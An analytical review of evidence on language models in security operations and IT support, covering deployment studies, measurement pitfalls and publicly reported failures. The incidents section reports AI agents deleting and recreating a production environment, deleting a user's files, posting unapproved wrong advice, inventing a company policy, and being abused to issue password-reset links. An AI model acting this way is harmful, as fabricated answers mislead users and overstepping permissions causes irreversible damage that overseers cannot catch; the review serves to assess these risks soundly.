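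Among posts that mentioned whether the writer had adopted such a tool, the share reporting active use nevertheless rose from 27% in the year to September 2024 to 58% in the year after. Adopters mostly used the tools for scripts and log queries (28% of posts) or for reports (26%), and less often for triage and incident response (18%). Only five posts described letting software handle whole classes of routine work without approval.

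*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* gives more detail on why people are cautious about using language models. Its 25 interviewees, from 17 organisations, included analysts, engineers and managers. They rated writing reports and summarising threat news as useful and feasible, but analysing incidents as much less feasible. Many complained that general-purpose models lacked information about their organisation. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft.

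Most interviewees blamed their own centre more than the model for such errors, because the centre had not given the model the right data. They may be right, and the missing knowledge about student tunnels at the university is a similar case. But several admitted they didn't understand how language models work, so their explanations are weaker evidence than their descriptions of what went wrong.

The interviewees worried most that people would stop checking and miss an attack. Most therefore thought that a model should raise too many alarms rather than too few and leave the final decision to a person. Some also argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, while others thought the models helped junior staff most. If both are right, junior staff benefit most from the models but are also the least able to spot their mistakes.

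### Distrust and behaviour

All but one of the 25 interviewees distrusted the companies that provide language models, mainly because a security operations centre (SOC) handles very sensitive data. Yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud models in their SOC. Nearly all recommended retrieval-augmented generation, but only one reported using it.

Many interviewees felt they had little choice but to adopt the technology, because attackers and competitors were adopting it too. People can therefore rely on a tool they distrust, so adoption figures are poor evidence of trust.

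The interviewees also described checking the models' output as normal practice, but a few admitted that they didn't always do it. The number who skip checks may be higher, since people tend to overstate how careful they are. One manager expected staff to become less careful as they get good answers day after day, until "at one point, they skip the review".

The usage records show that analysts mainly distrusted the software's verdicts. The eSentire analysts rarely asked for verdicts, and the university analysts changed a third of them while keeping most of the text. Relying on the software for the text but not the verdict is sensible if the text is correct, but a verdict depends on the evidence in the report. An analyst who accepts an incomplete search may repeat the software's mistake while believing she has made an independent decision.

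The university's records also give reason to question the interviewees' preference for too many alarms. The companion tended to raise too many, and analysts dismissed or downgraded 34 of its 70 uncertain and malicious verdicts. They may have been right every time, but analysts who get used to downgrading the software's verdicts could also downgrade a correct one, just as they can come to ignore a detector that raises too many false alarms. Nobody has tested whether this happens with language models in daily work.

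### Nobody counted the missed attacks

The eSentire study by Singh and colleagues recorded queries, the university study by Banstola and colleagues recorded what analysts filed, and Microsoft's comparison by Bono and colleagues recorded time. None of the three counted missed attacks, and the interviews and forum posts contain only opinions about that risk.

Independent experts could count missed attacks by reviewing a random sample of closed alerts, but this takes a lot of work when attacks are rare. If 0.01% of alerts come from attacks, as at the centre that Yang and colleagues studied, reviewers would have to reread about 10,000 closed alerts to find one missed attack, even if the centre had missed every attack. At ten minutes per alert, that would take nearly 1,700 hours.

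Planting attacks, as Kersten and colleagues did in a live centre, would take fewer resources. A centre with a tool like the companion could send the resulting alerts through the normal queue, some with the tool's draft attached and some without. Comparing how many planted attacks the analysts closed in each group would show whether the drafts cause them to miss more.

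## AI in IT helpdesks and employee support

Users usually notice when a problem remains, so a helpdesk could count many of its mistakes by asking them a few days later whether the fix worked. None of the studies below did that. They used substitutes such as staff votes, customer ratings, repeat contacts and evaluations by other language models, and some of their headline figures depend heavily on which substitute they used.

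The software can sort tickets, suggest replies to a support worker, or deal with the user directly. A support worker may notice a badly sorted ticket or a wrong suggestion, but when the software deals with the user directly, nobody sees its answer before the user does.

### Sorting tickets

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses a language model to decide which support tickets on its cloud platform need urgent attention. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *TickIt*. The routing classifiers covered earlier typically read a ticket once, when it arrives. TickIt rereads the conversation after each new message, because customers often mention important details late. It works as follows:

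1. The model writes out its reasoning and picks a category, such as system failure, customer complaint or asset loss. The category "Others" means that the ticket doesn't need escalation.
2. If the ticket does need escalation, the model summarises the problem and names the product involved, if it can.
3. Ordinary software compares this summary with those of tickets that are already escalated. It links close matches, so that an outage reported by fifty customers doesn't set off fifty alarms.
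4. If there is no close match, the responsible team gets an alert with buttons for approving or rejecting it. These votes later serve as training data.

Between August and December 2024, TickIt processed 20,066 tickets and escalated 2,012 of them. Staff voted on 472 of the escalations and approved about 81%.

The researchers trained the model on votes from the first three months and tested it on 160 tickets from the last two. Precision was 81.8% and recall 91.2%, for an F1 score of 0.86. Among methods that used a smaller, older kind of language model, the best F1 score was 0.80.

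The 91.2% recall is a share of the escalations that staff had approved, not of all urgent tickets. The test included only tickets that TickIt had already escalated, so it left out any urgent ones that TickIt had overlooked.

The precision figure is also weak evidence. If the test tickets had the same mix as the votes overall, about 130 of the 160 deserved escalation. In that case, the model escalated about 118 of those 130, but also about 26 of the other 30. A program that escalated all 160 would have had a precision of 81%, a recall of 100% and a higher F1 score, about 0.90.

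The figures from deployment are more useful. TickIt escalated one ticket in ten, and staff approved most of the escalations they voted on. To find out how many urgent tickets it missed, someone would have to review a sample of the roughly 18,000 it did not escalate.

Liu and colleagues also found that customers who exaggerated caused needless escalations, while serious faults described blandly could be overlooked. Other errors occurred when customers didn't name the product. For example, "Multiple instances have encountered errors" may be an emergency if the instances are machines with graphics processors, but if they are scheduled data-processing jobs, it often means only that a few retries failed. A better model would not fully solve this problem, because the ticket doesn't identify the product. The problem may be worse at an ordinary helpdesk, where many users don't know which product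 has failed.

Tickets that TickIt escalated took 39% less time to resolve than tickets that people escalated. The researchers attribute this to more accurate analysis, but they did not assign tickets at random. Once TickIt was running, people may have mostly escalated unusual cases that it missed, which could take longer to resolve regardless of who escalates them.

The paper estimates that TickIt saves ten person-days of work every day, assuming that a person needs one minute to review a ticket. TickIt handled about 130 tickets a day, which a person could review once in just over two hours. The total comes close to ten person-days only if somebody would otherwise reread the conversation after each of roughly 4,300 daily messages, which few support teams would do.

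Finding similar past tickets was harder for general-purpose models. *TeleEval-OS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of telecommunications work, tested 14 models, including GPT-4o. The best of these models, which are now old, scored 28.17 out of 100 at picking matching tickets from a long list.

### Suggesting replies to support workers

The best-known study of AI in support work is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). It covers 5,172 human support agents who answered technical questions from small American businesses about software for tasks such as payroll. Most worked in the Philippines, and a typical chat lasted about 40 minutes.

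The tool used GPT-3, a model from 2020, further trained on the company's own chats, with extra weight given to those by the best agents. During a conversation, it suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and the agent could use, edit or ignore them. If it had too little training data on a topic, it suggested nothing.

The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, and 1,636 agents received it. The researchers used difference-in-differences, as Microsoft did for Security Copilot adopters, to compare these agents with those who did not yet have the tool. Managers chose who got it first, so the rollout was not randomised, but several other methods of analysis gave similar results.

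| Measure | Average before the tool | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved per hour | 1.97 | +15% |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | −8.5% |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | About +15% |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points, not statistically significant |
| Customer satisfaction score | 80 | No meaningful change |

Almost all of the gain came from handling more chats, partly by running several at once. This helps a helpdesk with a long queue, but it doesn't mean customers were more likely to get a solution.

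The gains were largest for new staff. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more problems per hour with the tool, while those with more than a year's experience did not improve. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not use it. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not improve significantly.

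The strongest agents also had small but statistically significant declines in the share of chats resolved and in customer satisfaction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the tool's suggestions may have distracted them or tempted them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. These agents still followed more of the suggestions over time, so their rising use of the tool was not a sign that it improved their work.

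Some of the benefit seems to have come from agents learning from the tool. When it broke down, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than before they had it, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. These estimates cover only speed, and they are noisy because breakdowns were rare.

The quality figures are also limited because the company used an algorithm to decide whether a chat had resolved the problem, based on the chat's text and whether the customer made contact again, and nobody checked whether the payroll software worked. Microsoft's trial with IT administrators did score answers for correctness, but on simulated tasks. Together, the two studies make it plausible that an assistant helps less experienced staff, but neither shows how often it leads them to give a customer wrong advice.

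A randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba found a similar pattern (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). The experiment covered 5,940 agents with less than a year's experience who handled refunds, returns and deliveries in early 2024. About half received an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution. Those agents used its suggestions in about a fifth of their chats.

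Access to the assistant cut the time to identify the customer's issue by 7.9% but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%, or about five seconds. Average ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. They rose by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings but fell by 0.28 points for the top fifth, and slightly more of the top fifth's customers came back with the same issue.

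Ni and colleagues found that top agents who used the assistant spent longer in other customers' chats, replied more slowly, and had more customers return within ten minutes. Bad suggestions were probably not the reason, since they found no sign that the assistant diagnosed issues less accurately for these agents. The results fit the idea that the assistant encouraged top agents to handle too many conversations at once, though the experiment wasn't designed to prove it.

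When the agent used the assistant, customers also sent shorter messages and fewer pictures, and more often just agreed. This may save everyone time in a refund case, but in an IT case the agent might miss an error message that a picture would have shown.

### How many suggested replies engineers accept

Alibaba's cloud business has tested how often its engineers would use a model's replies to technical questions (Ma, Shen and colleagues, *Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents with Latent Logic Augmentation*, 2026). In a blinded comparison on 1,000 past tickets, the engineers accepted 46.63% of the replies from the best model, a small one trained on the business's own tickets. They accepted 39.14% from Qwen3.7-Max, a much larger general model, and 32.80% from the small model before training.

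Some of the rejected replies may have been acceptable. One customer asked how to tell which data tables had already synchronised. A support worker could reasonably ask what kind of synchronisation the customer was using, or point to either of two pages that show the answer. The record contains only the reply that somebody sent, so a test that treats it as the single right answer would mark good alternatives as errors. An accepted reply could also turn out to be wrong once the customer tries it.

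Drafted replies can still be useful to engineers who accept fewer than half of them, because they can discard a bad draft in seconds. At Alibaba, an engineer approves every reply before a customer sees it. Without that step, customers would also receive the replies that engineers now reject.

### Amazon's VIGIL pilot

Amazon tested VIGIL, software that works without such a reviewer, in a ten-week pilot on 100 Windows computers of a single HP model (Ahuja, Kordjazi and colleagues, 2026). The company chose this model because it generated many support requests. Participants agreed to try VIGIL before contacting human support.

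VIGIL runs on the user's own computer, although the language model behind it runs in Amazon's cloud. After a user reports a problem, the software proceeds as follows:

1. It diagnoses the computer with a fixed set of tools. These show, for example, how long the machine has been running, which programs use the most processing power, how full the disk is, whether the network works and which security updates are missing.
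2. It retrieves relevant articles from the company's IT website and similar cases that support engineers have solved.
3. It writes a repair plan and carries it out one step at a time. After each step it checks the computer's condition, and if that has worsened, it changes the plan or refers the case to a person.

In one case, a user reported that applications kept crashing. VIGIL found that a background process was using too much memory, retrieved a matching solution and restarted the relevant service, all in about half a minute.

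Before any command can change the computer, separate software checks it against written rules. This software lets low-risk commands run automatically. For moderate-risk commands, it warns the user, explains the purpose and likely effect, and waits for consent. It blocks high-risk commands.

The deny rules are the strongest of these protections because they don't rely on the model's judgement or the user's. The warnings are weaker because a user who couldn't diagnose the fault may also be unable to tell whether the proposed repair is sensible, and her wish for a working computer gives her a reason to click "yes". The paper doesn't report how many commands fell into each group, how often users refused, or whether any repair made things worse.

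### What VIGIL's headline figures measure

The claim that VIGIL supports "self-service resolution in 82% of matched cases" is based on a language model's estimates, not a count of repaired computers. The researchers searched more than 60,000 past support cases for ones similar to each of the 153 VIGIL sessions, and found matches for 60 sessions. The language model then estimated whether the user could have solved the problem without human help. The 82% combines the 39% of matched cases in which it had high confidence and the 43% in which it had medium confidence.

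That is about 49 sessions, or 32% of all 153. Only about 23 sessions, or 15%, had high confidence. The true share of solved problems could be higher or lower, since the estimate leaves out the 93 unmatched sessions, which may have involved more unusual problems. The number of participants who later contacted human support about the same problem would have been a better measure, but the paper doesn't give it.

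Ahuja and colleagues also report 39% fewer "interaction rounds", based on a median of 11 cycles for VIGIL and 18 turns for human support. But a cycle is an internal step, such as running a tool, while a turn is part of a conversation between two people. The comparison could even understate VIGIL's advantage, since its users had to do little beyond describing the problem. Counting the messages a user sends before the problem is fixed would be more informative.

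The researchers' claim that VIGIL made diagnosis at least four times faster depends on their assumption that active diagnosis took up 10% of the time in human support contacts. VIGIL took a median of 36.5 seconds. Human support contacts lasted a median of 26.5 minutes, 10% of which is about 2.7 minutes, but the records don't show how much of that time was active diagnosis. If the true share were 5%, VIGIL would be only about twice as fast. Another language model gave VIGIL five quality scores, the lowest of which was 7.1 out of 10 for root-cause accuracy.

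Users who answered the survey gave VIGIL 86.2 out of 100 for usability, compared with an average of 68 for other systems, and 4.29 out of 5 for trust. But only 23 of the 100 participants answered, and people who had given up on the tool may have been less likely to do so.

The 16 respondents who had sessions without a matching past case gave an average usability score of 89.2. The paper takes this as a sign that on-device diagnosis is valuable even without past solutions. The figures imply an average of about 79 for the other seven respondents. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

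The pilot is reasonable evidence that such software can run on work computers and that some employees enjoy using it. It doesn't establish how many problems the software fixed.

### Answering supercomputer users' questions

In *Before the Ticket*, Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella (2026) tested five systems at Purdue University's research computing centre by comparing their answers to 400 past support tickets kept out of the training data. The centre's users include physicists, biologists and economists who need powerful shared computers but often have no training in running them.

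All five systems used fairly small models, because the university doesn't allow ticket data to leave its own systems. The first row of the table is Llama 3 8B, unmodified. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a copy of it on 11,244 questions and answers from old tickets. Two other systems used retrieval-augmented generation, one drawing on the centre's user guides and the other on the old tickets. The combined system merged the fine-tuned model's answer with the answer from the guide-based system.

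The second column shows how similar the answers were to those of the centre's staff, on a scale where unrelated text scores about 0 and identical text scores 1. The completeness column shows the average grade, from 1 to 5, that two language models, Qwen and Gemma, gave the answers.

| System | Similarity to staff answer | Correctness (Qwen) | Correctness (Gemma) | Completeness | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
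| Unmodified model | 0.06 | 3.34 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 255 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.27 | 3.21 | 3.19 | 2.85 | 76 |
| Search in user guides | 0.02 | 3.18 | 2.38 | 2.81 | 154 |
| Search in old tickets | 0.12 | 3.15 | 2.58 | 3.11 | 184 |
| Combined system | 0.04 | 3.00 | 2.32 | 2.63 | 112 |

The fine-tuned model scored highest on similarity and on average correctness. Its lead in similarity came partly from having learned to write like the answers in the test. Its lead in correctness depended on the judge. Gemma scored the fine-tuned model far above the rest, while Qwen scored the unmodified model slightly higher. A study with only one of these judges would have missed this disagreement.

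Longer answers tended to get higher marks for completeness, even though the judges' instructions said that length was not a merit. The longer answers were no more correct than the shorter ones, and adding steps that don't apply to a user's problem can be worse for the user than leaving them out.

Both judges rated the combined system the least correct, even though its two sources complemented each other. The fine-tuned model was clearly better on 144 questions and the user guides on 44. But the combined system had a rule to favor the guides when the sources disagreed on a fact, and its answers stayed closer to the guides in 78% of cases. On 30% of questions, the merged answer scored at least half a point below the worse of the two answers it came from.

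Choosing the better of the two answers to each question would have raised average correctness from 3.20 to 3.41. Barezi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing automatically, but neither beat the fine-tuned model alone. They therefore suggest showing the answer from the guides beside the fine-tuned model's, as a second opinion. If the two conflict, a newcomer might not know which to follow, though an expert could make good use of both.

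The most widely useful lesson is that a model trained on unedited old tickets would tell users it had granted them access when nothing had happened. Many old tickets end with a message such as "I've added you to the standby queue", because a staff member had done something the user could not. The researchers had another model rewrite these answers as instructions for requesting the change. They then removed 632 answers that still claimed an action or described a temporary state, such as maintenance on one machine.

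This step probably prevented many false answers, but it also changed what the test measures. If only staff can increase a user's storage, the best possible answer explains how to ask them, and it can earn full marks while the user still has no space for her files.

The test questions may also be easier than live ones. A model extracted each question from the whole conversation, so some may include details the user gave only after staff asked for them. The researchers left out tickets that the model labelled unresolved, which would remove some of the hardest problems. Staff at the centre have begun to grade a sample of the answers, and their grades would be better evidence than those of two judges that disagree.

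### Why a closed or deflected ticket may not be a solved problem

A self-service tool "deflects" a ticket when someone uses it and then doesn't contact the helpdesk. Deflection is easy to count, and it matters to an organisation that pays for each ticket, but it includes people whose problems weren't solved. If 100 employees use a chatbot and 80 never open a ticket, the deflection rate is 80%. If 30 of those 80 gave up or asked a colleague, the chatbot solved at most 50 problems without the helpdesk. Hiding the helpdesk's phone number would also raise the deflection rate, even if the chatbot solved no more problems.

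A closed ticket doesn't always mean the problem was solved. Some helpdesks close a ticket when the user doesn't reply, as the University of Central Florida's policy allows. At Alibaba, customers came back about the same issue within three days after 38% of chats. Giving agents access to the AI assistant raised customers' ratings but didn't measurably change this rate. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant gave agents no new powers, such as the ability to approve refunds they couldn't approve before. Much IT support has the same limit, since advice isn't enough for an employee who needs permissions that only an administrator can grant.

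Repeat contacts are a better measure than closures, but they also contain errors. A customer may return only to ask when the refund will arrive, so the 38% is not a failure rate. The measure also misses customers who give up or come back after a week. How much it misses probably depends on the fault. An employee who can't open her email will almost certainly return, but one with a slow laptop may learn to live with it, and one whose computer has stopped installing security updates may not know that anything is wrong.

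Deflection can also distort the helpdesk's other figures. If a chatbot takes over password resets, the tickets that still reach staff are harder on average, so their mean time to resolution rises even if they work as well as before. Comparing the chatbot's session times with the staff's would then be misleading, because the chatbot handles easier problems.

A fairer test would randomly assign employees with similar problems to the software or to a person, and check a week later whether each problem was gone. Staff could phone a sample of users, including those who never opened a ticket. Software such as VIGIL could do some of the checking, because it already runs on the user's computer and could detect whether the application still crashes. That check would not reveal whether the software had misinterpreted the complaint and repaired something else, so staff would still need to make some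 of the calls.

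## Publicly reported failures of AI in support and operations

Some failures of automated support and operations become public because customers complain, employees talk to reporters, or the law requires a notice. In six such incidents from 2022 to 2026, the software made up a fact, had permission to do too much, acted without a working check, or repeated false information from the web.

### Invented facts

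In April 2025, Cursor, an AI-assisted program for writing code, began logging some users out when they switched devices. Its maker, Anysphere, used a language model to send the first reply to support emails under the name "Sam". One user who asked about the logouts received an email describing them as intentional because Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", eWeek reported, but the company had no such policy.

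The story spread after a user posted about it on Hacker News and Reddit. Fortune cited reports of users cancelling their subscriptions. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes an apology from co-founder Michael Truell, who confirmed that customers could use several machines. The real cause was a change meant to improve session security, which had accidentally ended some sessions. Anysphere refunded the user and began labelling AI replies to support emails, according to Fanatical Futurist (2025).

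The invented policy did more harm than admitting ignorance would have, because it hid a real bug. A user who believed the policy had no reason to write again, and a helpdesk that counts deflected tickets would have recorded a success. The new label warns people to be careful, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate.

An older case shows that a link to the correct policy may not be enough either. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed a flight after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested applying for the reduction after the trip. According to the law firm DWW, its answer linked to a page that contradicted this. Airline employees later told Moffatt that Air Canada did not allow applications after travel.

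In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held the airline responsible for a wrong answer from its chatbot. According to Business Law Today, the tribunal awarded about 650 Canadian dollars plus interest and fees, and found that customers need not check one part of a website against another. The decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI, as McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out, so the case is better evidence about who pays for a wrong answer than about language models. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are now making businesses bear the cost of policies that their chatbots invent.

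### Excessive permissions

In mid-December 2025, customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system. Nexa's *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a copy of a later Financial Times article, adds that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

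Employees told the newspaper, in a passage quoted on Hacker News, that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who operated them. The engineer in this case did not need a second person's approval. Kiro normally requests authorisation before it acts, but Amazon said that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

In its published reply, Amazon blamed "user error" and said no customers had enquired about the interruption. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, AWS called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

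As Amazon says, a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but a person might not have chosen to delete the environment. Permissions limit how much harm a mistake can do, but how often the agent makes mistakes depends partly on its judgement. Peer review is a sensible response to both overly broad permissions and poor judgement.

Someone using AI on a personal computer may have no colleague to review what it does. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026) reports that the professor also lost a year of lecture notes. People without technical training may not realise that permission to edit a folder can include permission to delete everything in it.

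### Missing checks

Meta had two incidents of this kind in 2026. In March, an employee asked an internal AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted its answer there without the employee's approval. The answer was wrong, and an engineer who followed it accidentally gave other employees access to sensitive data.

The exposure lasted about two hours, and Meta rated it at its second-highest severity level. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that the news site The Information broke the story and that the incident prompted a security review. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026), said that the agent had only posted a response and that the engineer could have avoided the problem with further checks.

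Asking for approval before posting might not have prevented the exposure, because the employee who consulted the agent may not have known the right answer either. Testing the advice before anyone applied it would have been a stronger safeguard.

The second incident affected many more people. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that Meta announced an AI support assistant in March to help users "resolve account problems". According to Techlicious, the company switched it on for every Facebook and Instagram account, and users could not opt out. The assistant could start a password reset for someone locked out of an Instagram account, and attackers used it to obtain reset links for other people's accounts.

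The abuse began on 17 April and Meta discovered it 44 days later, on 31 May, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), which lists 20,225 people as affected. By 31 May, instructions were circulating on Telegram, and attackers had defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the attackers also claimed to have taken short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars.

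Meta disabled the assistant, cancelled the reset links it had sent and told affected users to reset their passwords. It also promised better email verification and a review of similar recovery systems, according to ThaiCERT's *Instagram Users Urged to Enable 2FA After Vulnerability Found*. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* says hijackings reportedly continued for a day after Meta first declared the problem solved.

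In a breach notice quoted in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security), Meta said its chatbot "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blamed a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address belonged to the account. Many reports instead described attackers tricking the chatbot. If Meta's account is correct, an ordinary web form with the same bug would have been just as easy to abuse.

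The incident therefore suggests that a model with access to accounts needs a working check outside the model, like the rules that block VIGIL's riskiest commands. It is weak evidence about how easily people can manipulate language models. The account owners could not have added such a check on the model, but a second login step, such as a texted code, would probably have protected them.

### False information from the web

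AI search tools often answer from web pages they have just retrieved, so scammers can influence the answers by publishing their own pages. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reported in September that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search had directed people to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks. A month later, Couch-Friedman's *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (2026) reported that travellers had lost thousands of dollars to such call centres.

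These tools needed no special permissions to cause harm, because the user made the call. Retrieval can reduce invented answers, but the tool then repeats whatever the retrieved pages contain. The mistake is also unusually hard for the victim to notice, because someone who calls the number to check the chatbot's advice reaches the scammer. A company's own support software can avoid the problem by taking phone numbers from a fixed list.

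### Disputed causes

In three of these cases, the operator blamed an employee or other software rather than the AI. That may be correct, but Amazon sells Kiro and Meta wants people to use its assistants, so both companies have an incentive not to blame the AI. Reporters have the opposite incentive, since a "rogue AI" makes a better headline than a badly configured role.

A series of outages in November 2026 was even harder to classify. AI models had been finding software flaws so quickly that companies were rushing to install the fixes. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly installed fixes to outages at several American banks and in an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. Bank of America had assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that an Anthropic model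 had exposed.

Some observers blamed the volume of fixes and the lack of time to test them. Forlini adds that it is unclear what information the AI tools gave the people who approved the changes. Lists of AI failures could reasonably include or omit these outages, so their totals are hard to compare.

Summaries can also make it unclear what happened. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary stating that the agent "acted without approval". This is accurate if it refers to the forum post, but a reader could easily conclude that the agent itself exposed the data.

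### Why a count of incidents is not a failure rate

A good incident report identifies the missing safeguard, which gives other organisations enough reason to check whether they lack it too. It can't establish how often the failure happens, because nobody reports the times the software worked.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells data security software, collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the total number of tasks and the number of unreported failures are unknown.

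Several articles about an incident may also depend on a single source. The AI Incident Database lists coverage of the Kiro case by Engadget and The Verge, but both articles rely on the Financial Times. The newspaper's information came from four unnamed people, and AWS never published its internal report, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

Dramatic failures also get more attention. Tom's Hardware published *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, but a chatbot's bad advice about a printer probably wouldn't make the news, even if such advice were thousands of times more common.

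*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots a fixed set of questions about shopping for some 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Only 9% of the answers that included a risky site also included a warning about it.

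These rates depend on the questions. Asking for a brand's regional website, for example, produced more risky answers. The rates also don't apply to telephone numbers. A similar test for those would have to count how often people receive the right number as well as the wrong one.

### Why failures in security centres rarely become public

None of the six incidents happened in a security operations centre, but this is little reason to think the software is more reliable there. Cursor's customers knew they had lost access, and Moffatt knew the airline had refused the refund, but nobody outside a security operations centre knows when a triage model wrongly closes an alert about an attack.

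If a model dismisses the first warning of an attack, the attack may come to light months later, but a public notice about it need not mention the model. Maine's register records when a breach happened and how many people it affected. Its entry for the Instagram breach describes it only as "Other" and mentions AI only in the name of an attached letter. A company could complete the same entry after an intrusion without disclosing that its software had dismissed a warning.

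Centres also have reasons to keep such mistakes private. A description of what a model overlooks could help the next attacker, and a company that monitors other organisations' systems could lose customers by admitting a mistake. Employees might still tell a reporter, as they did at Amazon, but only if someone has discovered that the model wrongly closed an alert.

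## How accurate AI answers to the public's security and repair questions are

Researchers can't tell from incident reports how often chatbots give bad answers, so they ask the chatbots a fixed set of questions and grade the responses. In the most recent tests, leading models answered most everyday security questions well. They did much worse when graders checked whether following the answers could cause harm, especially in phone repair.

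### Early tests

In *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?*, Chen, Arunasalam and Celik (2023) collected 122 common misconceptions from academic research. One was that websites are trustworthy if they use HTTPS, the encrypted connection that browsers have often marked with a padlock. In March 2023 they asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether each claim was true. ChatGPT refuted 70.5% of the misconceptions and endorsed 16.4%, while Bard refuted 72.1% and endorsed 26.2%. The other answers took no clear position.

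When the researchers asked each question five times, ChatGPT endorsed 27.0% of the misconceptions at least once and Bard 30.3%. With reworded questions, the figures rose to 33.6% and 39.3%. Part of the increase over asking once arises because five attempts give a chatbot more chances to make a mistake. The test also contained only claims the researchers considered false, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored perfectly.

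In *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained* (Prakash, Lee and colleagues, 2024), security researchers graded 900 GPT-4 answers to open questions, most of them taken from the help pages of security agencies, companies and universities. They found no factual errors in 73% of the answers and no important gaps in 68%. Only 415 answers, or 46%, were accurate, thorough, relevant and direct. This is a strict standard, because one wrong statement was enough to fail an answer of more than 300 words.

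GPT-4 did worst on how-to questions, where only 57% of its answers were thorough. Its answers also fell short more often on questions about particular products. The most common fault in answers from GPT-4, Gemini and Llama was wrong or incomplete menu directions. For example, Gemini's directions for Safari included opening "Preferences", which was no longer in the browser's menu.

Outdated advice is harder for users to notice than a missing menu item. One example is the advice to change every password regularly, which the US standards agency NIST no longer recommends. Llama also told users that a padlock showed a site was "secure and legitimate", although criminals can easily get one for a fake site.

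### Prompts from the public

The early tests used questions that researchers or organisations had written. For *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), Kim, Wu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon instead searched WildChat, a collection of 3.2 million conversations between people and chatbots. They used language models to help identify 14,727 English prompts about security and privacy. One person asked whether the shopping app Temu was safe, and another wanted help writing an appeal to Google about a blocked account.

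The team selected 270 prompts that asked for advice, 30 in each of nine categories, and gave each one to five current models ten times. The three commercial models could search the web.

To grade the answers, the researchers used a checklist for each prompt. One prompt asked whether phishing sites often use addresses that begin with "paypal.com" but continue with something else. Its checklist has eight items, including whether the answer:

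- says yes
- explains that the end of the domain name, not the beginning, identifies the site's owner
- advises the user to go directly to PayPal's own site or app
- avoids false reassurance, such as the claim that a padlock proves a site is legitimate.

Two language models drafted each checklist, and two researchers combined the drafts. Three models then used the checklists to score every answer from 1 to 10, where 7 or more means good. The researchers averaged the three scores because GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each gave their own answers the highest marks.

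| Model | Average score | Prompts with "good" answers | Prompts answered consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 8.67 | 98% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 8.52 | 94% | 94.4% |
| Claude 4.7 | 8.47 | 91% | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 77% | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 | 6.71 | 47% | 97.4% |

A prompt counts as having "good" answers if its ten answers average at least 7. Nine answers scoring 8 and one scoring 2 would average 7.4, so the 98% for GPT 5.5 doesn't rule out an occasional bad answer, and a user normally sees only one of the ten.

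Most of the lowest-scoring answers got a fact wrong. Llama 4 incorrectly answered that Google's business software can delete inactive accounts automatically. It also mistook "dox", which means to publish someone's private details, for the antibiotic doxycycline. Some answers lost marks because the checklists reward refusing certain requests, such as how to get around a school's website filter. The scores therefore don't measure accuracy alone.

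The results may not hold for the whole public either, because WildChat's users probably have more interest in technology than most people.
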